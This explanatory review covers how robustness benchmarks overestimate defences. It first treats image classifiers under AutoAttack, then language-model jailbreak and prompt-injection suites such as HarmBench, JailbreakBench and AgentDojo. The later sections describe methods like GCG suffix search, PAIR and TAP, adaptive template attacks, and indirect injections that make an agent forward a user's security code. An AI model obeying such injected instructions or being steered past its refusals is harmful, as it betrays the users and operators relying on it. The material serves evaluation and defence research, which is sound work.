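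In May 2026, a network trained with MIMIR led the software's ImageNet table with 59.68 per cent, ahead of one by Liu and colleagues with 59.56 per cent. The evaluation uses 5,000 images, so the gap is six images, which is too small to show that the first network is better.

The ranking has changed little since 2024. A copy of the CIFAR-10 table that Nicholas Carlini used in a test question for language models, dating from February 2024 or later, has 95 entries. By April 2026, the table had gained only the two networks by Bartoldson and colleagues and the two MeanSparse models. None of the papers in the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet tables is from 2025 or 2026. A February 2026 record of the project's code, based on data about six months old, lists the last change as 11 months old.

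The software's ImageNet table also lacks a much higher score. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported 71.0 per cent under AutoAttack, more than 11 points above the table's first entry, for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. The full leaderboard contains a few models that the software does not. Unlike RobustML, RobustBench does not depend on volunteers for its basic scores, but it still depends on them to submit every new entry to either list and for most corrections.

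## 2021 to 2026: image defences that passed AutoAttack and later failed

RobustBench does not accept classifiers that use randomness in their predictions or run an optimisation loop for each image. Researchers kept designing such classifiers and often tested them with AutoAttack. Some had robust accuracies that would have ranked near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, but other attacks later lowered these figures, in one case from 62 to 11 per cent.

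AutoAttack can overestimate robustness for three reasons. The evaluator may use it on a kind of defence it was not designed for, or run it with unsuitable settings, for example with inaccurate gradients. In both cases AutoAttack still does its original job as well as it did in 2020. The third reason is that a defence can exploit something fixed in the suite, such as its definition of a successful attack, even when the evaluator uses the suite as intended. Only this makes the suite stale in the strict sense. For example, MeanSparse hid gradients from AutoAttack while following RobustBench's entry rules.

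### Defences that run an optimisation for each image

An ordinary trained network applies the same calculation to every image. An adaptive test-time defence also runs an optimisation for each image, either to clean up the image or to adjust the network to it. ("Adaptive" here is unrelated to adaptive attacks.) *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) reports attacks on nine such defences on CIFAR-10. The attacker is assumed to know everything about the defence except the random numbers it will draw.

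| Defence | Computing time, relative to the static network | Reported | Under the new attack | Static network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues (SODEF) | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Shi and colleagues | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
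| Qian and colleagues | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Mao and colleagues | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Yoon and colleagues (ADP) | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The radius is 8/255, except for Chen and colleagues' defence, where it is 2/255. They claimed 50 per cent, but Croce and colleagues had to retrain the model and could reproduce only 34.5 per cent.

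Four of the nine defences made the network inside them less robust. The differences are mostly small (1.7 points for SODEF, or 17 images out of 1,000), but these defences added computation without improving robustness. Only ADP kept a large gain. It raised an undefended network's robust accuracy from zero to 33.7 per cent, which is still well below what adversarial training achieves.

At least three of the nine teams ran AutoAttack on the static network alone, then fed the resulting images to the full defence. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image unaltered if the network already mislabels it or if the attack finds no adversarial example. When the static network is fairly robust, most of the returned images are therefore unaltered, and the defence scores well by classifying them correctly. AutoAttack also stops altering an image once the static network mislabels it, so its adversarial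 examples may be only just across the decision boundary and easy for a second system to undo.

Images transferred in this way reduced SODEF's accuracy to 60.9 per cent. Croce and colleagues then ran Auto-PGD on the static network and always kept the image with the highest loss, whether or not it had fooled that network. Accuracy fell to 52.2 per cent. Auto-PGD is part of AutoAttack, so the search method had been good enough, and the evaluators had saved the wrong images. Mao and colleagues' own results had shown a sign of this problem. Accuracy was 67.79 per cent under AutoAttack and 63.83 per cent under Carlini and Wagner's older attack, although a suite of strong attacks should reduce accuracy at least as much as a single older one.

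Alfarra and colleagues' defence failed for another reason. It alters each image to increase the classifier's confidence in the label it already predicts. Apart from rare numerical errors, this cannot change the label, so any image that fools the static network also fools the defended one. But it makes the classifier confident almost everywhere, so small changes to an image barely alter the scores. This gives little guidance to gradient attacks or to Square Attack, which RobustBench relies on to reveal gradient masking. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that needs only the final label, and measured 66.6 per cent robust accuracy with or without the defence. Auto-PGD images transferred from the static network lowered both figures to 63.7 per cent. Alfarra and colleagues had noted that transferred images get round their defence, but their published figure of 79.2 per cent came from tests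 without them.

Shi and colleagues had based their figure on the fast gradient sign method, which beat PGD in many of their tests, a known symptom of gradient masking. The defence cleans each image in several steps. The new attack averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images instead of using only the gradient at the last one. This pushed the whole sequence towards an error and reduced accuracy from 51.02 to 3.7 per cent.

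Croce and colleagues needed only existing tools, but the best combination varied by defence, so they could not offer a standard test to replace AutoAttack. Instead, they gave evaluators a checklist that includes transferring high-loss images to the defence, even when those images failed on the static network, and using black-box attacks to check that the defence does better than that network. They still thought test-time defences were worth pursuing.

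### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

Diffusion models generate images by reversing a process that gradually covers an image in noise. After $t$ steps of the process, an image $x_0$ has become

$$x_t = \sqrt{1 - v_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{v_t}\; \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random Gaussian noise and $v_t$ is the total variance of the noise so far. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a schedule in which $v_t$ is 0.012 after 30 steps and 0.606 after 300. After 30 steps the original image has a weight of 0.99 and the noise a weight of 0.11. After 300 steps the weights are 0.63 and 0.78. A trained network removes the noise again, a little at a time.

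DiffPure, by Nie and colleagues (2022), adds noise to every incoming image and then removes it with a diffusion model before classifying the image. The noise is meant to swamp the attacker's small changes but leave enough of the picture for the model to restore. If the defender adds too little noise, the attack still works, and if they add too much, the model may restore a different object. The classifier needs no adversarial training. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64 per cent on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

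To compute a gradient through DiffPure, an attacker must backpropagate through dozens of runs of the denoising network, and storing all the intermediate results takes an impractical amount of memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which avoids the storage by solving a second equation backwards. The method is exact in theory, but in practice the numerical solver limits the gradient's accuracy.

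Lee and Kim computed gradients through a surrogate, a shorter version of the diffusion process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. A short enough version fits in memory, so the attacker can backpropagate through it directly. This gradient only approximates the full defence's, and the attacker tests the resulting images on the full defence. Lee and Kim also compared AutoAttack with ordinary PGD, running PGD for 200 steps and averaging the gradient over 20 random draws at each step (EOT).

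| Attack on DiffPure | How the attacker got the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | skipped the cleaning step | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT | adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | surrogate | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | surrogate | 46.84% |

The better gradient lowered measured accuracy under PGD by 27.54 points. With the same surrogate gradient, AutoAttack still left accuracy 16.76 points higher than PGD did. A researcher who corrected the gradient but kept using AutoAttack would have removed less than half of the overestimate that Lee and Kim found.

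BPDA, which had broken PixelDefend in 2018, was the weakest of these attacks. Researchers had treated it as the strongest attack available against later purification methods, and Lee and Kim measured lower robust accuracy for those methods too. GDMP, another diffusion defence, fell from 75.59 per cent under BPDA to 24.06 per cent under Lee and Kim's attack. DISCO, which cleans images without a diffusion model, fell from 47.18 per cent to zero. For ADP, they measured 59.53 per cent under AutoAttack and 33.48 per cent under PGD with EOT, close to the 33.7 per cent that Croce and colleagues had found with different settings.

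SODEF failed against the standard AutoAttack suite once the attack had correct gradients. Kang and colleagues had also used the adjoint method to compute gradients, and had reported robust accuracy of 57.76 per cent. Lee and Kim ran AutoAttack on SODEF with ordinary backpropagation and got 49.28 per cent, below the 53.69 per cent of the network without the defence.

DiffPure combines randomness with a long chain of computations. The randomness may explain why the suite did worse on it, since AutoAttack's documentation warns users about random defences, but randomness alone does not always defeat the suite. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) tested AutoAttack on randomised ensembles of adversarially trained networks. The ensembles' accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly below the average accuracy of their member networks when PGD attacked each one separately,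 so the suite worked well.

*ADBM* (2024) checked the surrogate result with the full gradient. Its attack saved memory by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the others, and averaged over many random draws. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 45.83 per cent with 100 denoising steps, and about 41 per cent with fewer steps or a faster sampler. These figures are close to the surrogate's 46.84, which suggests that the approximation was good. The paper argues that such tests are worth the large amount of computation they require.

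DiffPure therefore kept a robust accuracy of 41 to 47 per cent. That is real protection, because the classifier behind it had no robustness training. Mądry and colleagues had reached about the same level with adversarial training in 2017, though DiffPure was slightly more accurate on ordinary images and needed far more computation for each one. Lee and Kim then proposed a version that cleans the image several times with gradually changing amounts of noise, and reported much better robustness under their own attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* accepts that earlier results had overestimated how much robustness diffusion models add.

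### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported in *Ensemble everything everywhere* about 72 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. The best CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench at the time had 42.67 per cent. Light adversarial training raised their figures to 78 and 51 per cent, which would have ranked first on both RobustBench leaderboards.

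The defence makes four copies of each photograph, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes to each, and gives the network all four at once. It also trains a small classifier on every inner layer, because an attack that makes the last layer classify a dog as a car usually leaves the middle layers still classifying it as a dog. Finally, it combines the layers' answers with a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to stop a few wrong answers from deciding the result.

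An invented case with three layers, the last of which an attacker has fooled, shows how the rule works.

| | Cat | Dog | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Layer 3 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 3.7 | 5 | 1.3 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Averaging the scores makes "dog" the winner, because one layer is very sure of it. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's row, which leaves 0, −2, −4 in the first row, 0, −1, −2 in the second and −7, 0, −8 in the third. It then subtracts the highest value in each column, which changes only the "bird" column here. Lastly it takes the second-highest value in each column, and "cat" wins. (The released code uses the third-highest value, from many more layers.)

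The score of each class depends on whichever layer supplies the second or third value. A small change to the image can change which layer that is, and an attacker can't predict the switch from the gradient. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this effect and compared it to a game of cat and mouse. k-Winners Take All, an earlier defence, relied on much the same effect and later failed.

They chose the right version of AutoAttack, the one for random defences, but ran it with only Auto-PGD, using two losses, and no gradient-free attack to reveal gradient masking. Because this version was slow, they used only 128 images for CIFAR-10. The 72 per cent is therefore 92 images, with a standard error of about 4 points. For CIFAR-100 they used 512 images, and they report 40.63 and 37.32 per cent for the two attacks but 48.16 per cent overall. The overall result is probably higher because it comes from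 classifying the attacked images again with new random choices, and some images that had fooled the network the first time no longer did.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also presented visual evidence. When they changed a blank image until the model classified it as a cat, the result had cat-like features, whereas attacks on ordinary networks produce what looks like noise. Attacks on robust models often produce recognisable features too, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesised that any model whose adversarial images make sense to people will be robust.

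Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested the original evaluation before attacking the defence. They retrained the model's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack found one for only 60 per cent of the images, so it was too weak to support any claim about the defence.

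For their own attack, they replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed adversarial images for that simpler model and then tried them on the original model. The table shows what each addition achieved on 100 test images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + images computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
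| + averaging over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more draws, other settings and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and an adapted Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD beat AutoAttack on both datasets, probably because it took more steps, which helped against the randomness. Removing CrossMax made the largest single difference on CIFAR-10. After Zhang and colleagues adapted Auto-PGD in the same way, it reached 13.8 per cent on CIFAR-10. One of the changes, starting with a larger radius and shrinking it, was already an option in the code but was off by default.

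Most of this failure comes from using AutoAttack on a randomised classifier, which its designers did not trust it to evaluate. But CrossMax would hide gradients in a deterministic network too, and in that respect the defence is closer to MeanSparse.

The attackers also made a serious mistake in their first version, which reported an accuracy near zero in November 2024. Their attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds and limited each round's changes to 8/255, but measured them from the previous round's result instead of the original photograph. Fort found the error in December while trying to reproduce the attack. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports total changes of 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two and 30.5/255 after four. All 20 rounds could in principle have reached 160/255. The attackers acknowledged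 the error and published the corrected figures in the table above. They now save the final images and check them with a separate program.

Fort also defended the method, reporting a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20 per cent on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model than the one in the public code, under an attack that kept within the limit. Zhang and colleagues had used the official training code because the larger models behind the best published results were not available, so nobody has independently tested those models. Both estimates could be right, but even the higher one is less than half of the original 48 per cent.

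His second argument is that the threat model's usual limit of 8/255 may be too generous for such small pictures. At a lecture in Lausanne, Fort showed the audience two images that had fooled the model within that limit, a house that it labelled "road" and a sea that it labelled "mountain". Given a short list of classes to choose from, most of the audience agreed with the model. If the change really turns a house into a road, the model has not made a mistake. Two hand-picked images cannot show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues looked at their own adversarial images and found that some made visual sense and others did not.

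### Decoy classes

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, argued that adversarial training is too strict because it requires a network to give an attacked image the same label as the original. They found that four adversarially trained networks tended to fail on the same images, and that up to 40 per cent of adversarial images fooled all four. Their alternative, DUCAT, adds a dummy class for each original class, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10.

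During training, an ordinary cat photograph has the target "75 per cent cat, 25 per cent dummy cat", and an attacked one has the target "100 per cent dummy cat". When the network is in use, a final step outside it turns each dummy answer back into the real class, so an attack that moves a photograph from "cat" to "dummy cat" doesn't change the final answer.

The defence raised accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 82.92 to 88.81 per cent, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74 to 58.61 per cent. The best of the 18 rival methods reached 53.65 per cent under AutoAttack. The network also follows all RobustBench's entry rules. In the same study, AutoAttack had also exposed a failure that PGD missed. A simpler version of the defence, trained to put ordinary images only in real classes and attacked images only in dummy classes, did very well against 10-step PGD but collapsed under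 AutoAttack.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken as soon as the network's highest output is not for the correct class. Yu, Feng and colleagues showed in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) that DUCAT exploits this rule. In the invented scores below, AutoAttack would stop at the second row.

| Image of a cat | Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | AutoAttack's rule | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
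| Original | 6.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | not broken | cat |
| Attacked, true class only | 5.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | broken | cat |
| Attacked, both classes | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.5 | broken | dog |

Training has made the dummy class the easiest wrong label to reach, so a search for any wrong label will usually end there. AutoAttack's targeted attacks have the same problem because they also count any wrong label as a success.

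The new attack succeeds only if some third class beats both the real class $y$ and its dummy $y+K$, where $K$ is the number of real classes. It raises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = \alpha\, \mathrm{CE}(\tilde z, y) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{CE}(\tilde z, y+K), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and $\tilde z$ is the logits $z$ divided by the gap between the two largest, which removes their scale much as the DLR loss does. The weight $\alpha$ directs the attack at whichever of the two classes is ahead. With $c = 2$, $\alpha$ is 0.88 for the original image above, so the attack mainly lowers "cat". In the second row, $\alpha$ is 0.31, so it mainly lowers "dummy cat".

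Yu and colleagues attacked DUCAT combined with ordinary adversarial training and with two variants of that training, MART and Consistency-AT. The last column below shows the results of 1,000 attack steps, some of which targeted particular classes.

| Images and training method | Without dummy classes, AutoAttack | With dummy classes, AutoAttack | With dummy classes, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
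| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 25.02% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 25.39% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

In all six cases the dummy classes seem to have made the network less robust. This comparison relies on AutoAttack's figures for the unmodified networks, but AutoAttack has been most accurate on adversarially trained networks like these. The networks with dummy classes are still more accurate on ordinary images. A chart in the same paper gives slightly different results for the first network, 56.80 per cent under AutoAttack and 26.42 per cent under the new attack. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the drop is about as large in both sets of results. On that network, three steps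 of the new attack were more effective than AutoAttack's 4,900.

Wang and colleagues anticipated that an attacker might bypass the dummy classes. They argued that white-box access covers the network's architecture, parameters, gradients and training data, but not the final step that converts dummy predictions into real ones. They also suggested that a defender could shuffle the pairs, so that an attacker would have to work out which dummy belongs to which class. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, this is weak protection, and the pairs would not stay secret for long, because anyone with the network could attack a few cat photographs and see which dummy class comes up.

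They also answered with an experiment, in which they ran PGD for 10 steps towards a randomly chosen class. They found this less effective than the untargeted attack, with 70.23 per cent of images surviving instead of 65.10 per cent. This was an adaptive attack, but it used few steps and a random target for each image, which is often hard to reach.

This case comes the closest of those here to strict staleness, because DUCAT exploited AutoAttack's fixed definition of success. An evaluator could test this by replacing each pair of outputs with the larger of the two, so that the network again has ten outputs, and running AutoAttack on those. AutoAttack's rule for success would then be correct. Yu and colleagues say that attacking the combined output is not enough, but they do not report this test. Their nearest evidence is that the attack became weaker when they made it switch abruptly between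 the two classes instead of blending them. If AutoAttack gave about 30 per cent on the merged outputs, its algorithms would still be adequate, and the evaluators would only have attacked an incomplete version of the defence.

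## 2023 to 2025: fixed prompt sets for testing language models

AutoAttack needs a labelled image, a small set of permitted changes to it, and gradients that direct the search towards an error. Researchers who began building common tests for chatbots in 2023 had no close equivalents, because a request has no single correct answer, an attacker can write anything, and gradients are a poor guide to which words to change. The new suites therefore relied more on stored text, and usually on another language model to judge whether an attack had worked.

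### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model comply anyway. If $G$ is the forbidden goal, the attacker has to

$$\text{find } P \text{ such that } \mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P),\, G) = \text{true}$$

where $P$ can be any text of any length, $\mathrm{LLM}(P)$ is the model's answer, and JUDGE decides whether the answer fulfils the goal.

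A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker inserts into a model's input to divert the model from its task. It works because language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text, with no formal way to tell them apart. In a direct injection, the user types text that overrides the operator's instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in an email or web page that the model will read. This is most dangerous for agents, which are language models that can use tools. A user might ask an agent to summarise the day's emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward a security code to a stranger.

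Researchers published four widely used suites between July 2023 and June 2024. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced AdvBench in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to test a new jailbreak method. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attacks on 33 models. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) added an archive of working jailbreaks and a leaderboard based on RobustBench's code. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covered indirect prompt injections against agents.

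| Suite | Test cases | Stored attack text | Attacks run afresh | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests | none | GCG, a search for suffixes | exact match for strings; a list of phrases or a person for requests |
| HarmBench | 510 harmful requests, 110 of them with images | templates, plain requests, prompts computed on other models | GCG, PAIR and others | a fine-tuned language model; text matching for copyright |
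| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests | prompts from four attacks | any that researchers submit | Llama-3-70B |
| AgentDojo | 629 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal | templates | any that researchers add | program code |

The models in these early tests date from 2023 and 2024. Developers have since replaced them, so the scores are now history.

### Writing the test cases

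Zou and colleagues wrote the first 50 requests and 100 strings in AdvBench by hand. They then had a language model without safety training write the rest, ten at a time, from five examples. The result was repetitive, and Mazeika and colleagues later counted only 58 distinct behaviours in it.

Mazeika and colleagues wrote HarmBench's requests themselves, guided by the usage policies of four AI companies. A hundred requests come with a background document, which makes the answers harder to find elsewhere. One team member used Google to find answers to half of 20 sampled AdvBench requests, but found none for 20 of the requests with documents. HarmBench reserves 100 of its 510 requests for developing attacks and defences, and the other 410 for the final test.

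JailbreakBench took 45 of its 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition, so good results on several of these suites are not independent evidence of robustness. It also pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic to detect models that refuse everything.

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. It pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases. By June 2026 there were more than 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

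### Stored text and fresh searches

A list of requests contains goals, and an attack has to turn each goal into an input that works. Zou and colleagues did this with greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which adds a suffix of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) to the request. It looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing, because a model that has started to agree usually carries on. The loss to minimise is

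$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\left(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\right)$$

where $x_{1:n}$ is the whole prompt including the suffix, and $x^{\star}$ is the agreeing phrase, $H$ tokens long.

PGD can move a colour value slightly in the direction of the gradient, but a token can only be replaced with another token. GCG therefore uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, then tests them.

1. For each of the 20 positions, use the gradient to list the 256 most promising replacements.
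2. Draw 512 single swaps at random from these 5,120.
3. Run the model on all 512 new prompts and keep the one with the lowest loss.

Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests against Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta. The suffix worked on 84 per cent of 100 new requests, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier method. Suffixes computed on open models also worked on closed ones. Trying several in turn succeeded on 86.6 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 2.1 per cent of requests to Claude 2.

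HarmBench combines attacks adapted to each target model with fixed ones. It runs GCG afresh on each open model, and it also runs PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers. The fixed attacks are human-written templates from the internet and suffixes that GCG computed on four open models. GCG needs a model's parameters, so closed models can be tested with the fixed suffixes but not with new ones.

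AgentDojo puts the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it and the agent will read it during the user's task. Its supplied attacks are templates. The best one is a claim that the agent must do another task first, and it succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7 per cent of cases when it included the names of the model and the user. With the wrong name for either, the rate fell to about 23 per cent. Choosing the best of four templates for each case added about 10 percentage points.

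Debenedetti and colleagues consider a static set of attacks unsatisfactory for prompt injection, so they built AgentDojo to let researchers add adaptive attacks while keeping the same tasks. But an evaluator who runs only the supplied attack templates is still using a fixed input set.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges on 300 prompts and answers that three experts had labelled. These are four of them.

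| Judge | Agreement with the experts | Harmless answers judged harmful | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Mazeika and colleagues had measured 93.2 per cent agreement for HarmBench's judge on their own set of answers. It did worse here largely because it flagged many harmless examples as harmful. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on the kind of answer it assesses, and new attacks may produce new kinds of answers.

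An injection that takes over the agent might also take over a language model acting as judge, so AgentDojo uses code to check what the agent did, for example whether it sent an email. This only works for goals that leave a trace a program can check.

### Comparing models and defences

Mazeika and colleagues also used HarmBench to test their own defence, R2D2, which is adversarial training with GCG. Zephyr 7B is a similar model trained without R2D2.

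| Attack | Success on Zephyr 7B | Success on R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Human-written templates | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP, a branching version of PAIR | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 resisted the attack it was trained against, but gave much less protection against attacks that rewrite the request in ordinary language. HarmBench revealed this weakness by including varied attacks, but Mazeika and colleagues then obscured it by ranking models on their average result over all attacks, the same mistake as in DEEPSEC. R2D2 came third among the open models, even though an attacker who chose TAP would have succeeded against it on at least 60.8 per cent of requests.

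They left out filters and other defences outside the model, because each needs its own adaptive attack. They thought an existing set of attacks was enough to assess defences built into the model.

JailbreakBench tests outside defences, but it replays prompts that attackers found on the undefended model. The same shortcut had made test-time defences for images look robust. One defence, a perplexity filter, rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. On the open model Vicuna, it cut GCG's success rate from 80 to 3 per cent, because GCG's suffixes are mostly gibberish. PAIR's prompts are fluent, and its success rate stayed at 69 per cent. Chao and colleagues say these scores are only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

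In AgentDojo the best defence was a tool filter, which makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any outside text. An agent that has chosen only a tool for reading emails can't be tricked into sending one. The filter lowered the attack success rate to 7.5 per cent, but in 17 per cent of the cases the user's task already requires every tool the attacker needs. A better attack on those cases could raise that rate without bypassing the filter.

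### Why prompt sets age faster than AutoAttack

Stored prompts can stop working within months as developers filter them out or train against them. Mazeika and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5, from June and November 2023. The success rate of the human-written templates fell from 24.5 to 2.8 per cent between the two versions, while that of plain requests without a template rose from 21.3 to 33.0 per cent. By November, wrapping a request in an old jailbreak made it much less likely to work, so the model had probably learned to recognise the templates. The November version was still vulnerable to TAP, which succeeded on 39.2 per cent of requests.

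Chao and colleagues found the same pattern with the most popular template from a website that collected jailbreaks. The template worked on 90 per cent of requests to Vicuna and on none to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and they suspect that OpenAI had patched its models against it. They hope that developers will train on their archive, which may make models safer but would spoil the archive as a test.

An evaluator could run fresh searches instead, as AutoAttack does, but for text these are slow and unreliable. GCG tests 512 prompts at each of 500 steps, so it runs the model 256,000 times for one request. AutoAttack needs about 9,700 passes for the hardest images, through far smaller networks. Mazeika and colleagues report 20 minutes per request on one data-centre processor, so HarmBench's 400 text requests would take more than five days for one model. The search may still fail on most requests, as in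 JailbreakBench, where GCG succeeded on 3 per cent of requests to Llama-2.

The set of permitted inputs also has no clear boundary. AutoAttack searches for perturbations within a known size limit, but a jailbreak can be a story, a translation, a coded message or a long conversation, and a suite covers only the kinds its designers thought of. When suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, a member of the team behind AdvBench spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, and nearly all of the reworded requests worked.

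Zou and colleagues argue that the threat model is clearer for attacks on chatbots than for earlier attacks on text classifiers, where changing a word could change the correct label. No wording should make a chatbot produce forbidden content, so any successful attack is a real failure of the model. This makes a successful attack easier to interpret, but it doesn't help an evaluator decide where to look for one or when to stop looking.

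Finally, attackers can exploit the judge. Some early methods used the same judge during the search and for the final score, which rewards prompts that fool the judge as well as prompts that fool the model. JailbreakBench forbids this. HarmBench provides a second judge for use during searches, but the second judge also made 26 of the main judge's 41 errors on the validation set. A prompt that exploits one of these shared errors would count as a success in the final test.

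### What fixed prompts are still good for

Replaying a stored prompt takes one query and no expertise, and anyone can repeat the test. This improved on earlier practice. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation methods in earlier papers, and showed that the answer length an evaluator allowed could by itself change the success rate by up to 30 per cent.

Fixed prompts can also catch regressions, where a new version of a model is worse than the old one. The rise from 21.3 to 33.0 per cent for plain requests to GPT-3.5, with no attack applied, is an example. Many real attackers are unsophisticated and copy whatever they find online, so a list of popular jailbreaks is a realistic test of what they would try. A model that fails it needs fixing before anyone spends money on testing it with stronger attacks.

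The suites are still in use. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as a standardised benchmark that is especially valuable for repeated rounds of safety training. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses AgentDojo as its main test for 13 models from six providers.

### Two early warnings

In April 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion showed in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* how much the standard attacks had missed. They designed an attack for each model, using what they knew about its training or learned from its outputs. They reported success on all 50 requests they took from AdvBench for every leading model they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama-2 and R2D2. In HarmBench, attacks had succeeded on at most 32.5 per cent of requests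 to the 7B version of Llama-2 and 60.8 per cent of requests to R2D2.

Their main method combined a hand-written template with random search, the technique behind Square Attack, to find a suffix that makes the model more likely to agree to the request. The method needs only the model's next-word probabilities, and it saves time by starting from a suffix that worked on another request.

The requests and judges differ between these studies, but JailbreakBench allows a fairer comparison on the same 100 requests.

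| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Popular template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Template with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

Llama-2 would have looked almost immune if tested with only the first three attacks. The new attack needed an average of 25 queries per request, not counting the work of preparing the template and the starting suffix. All three inventors of the attack also worked on JailbreakBench, so the comparison is not independent, but the prompts are public and anyone can replay them. The result for R2D2 also contradicts the view that an existing set of attacks is enough to test defences built into the model.

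The second warning, about agents, came from *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025). Zhan, Fang and colleagues used adaptive attacks against eight published defences and bypassed all of them, with success rates consistently above 50 per cent. They attributed the defences' apparent strength to insufficient testing against such attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues had already predicted that one simple defence, repeating the user's instructions after each use of a tool, would fail once an injection told the agent to ignore later instructions.

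The defences may still have helped despite an attack success rate above 50 per cent, since an undefended agent might have failed more often. But an attacker who can send many emails needs only one to work. Zhan and colleagues published their results several months before Nasr and colleagues reported breaking twelve defences with adaptive attacks, including some defences against jailbreaks.

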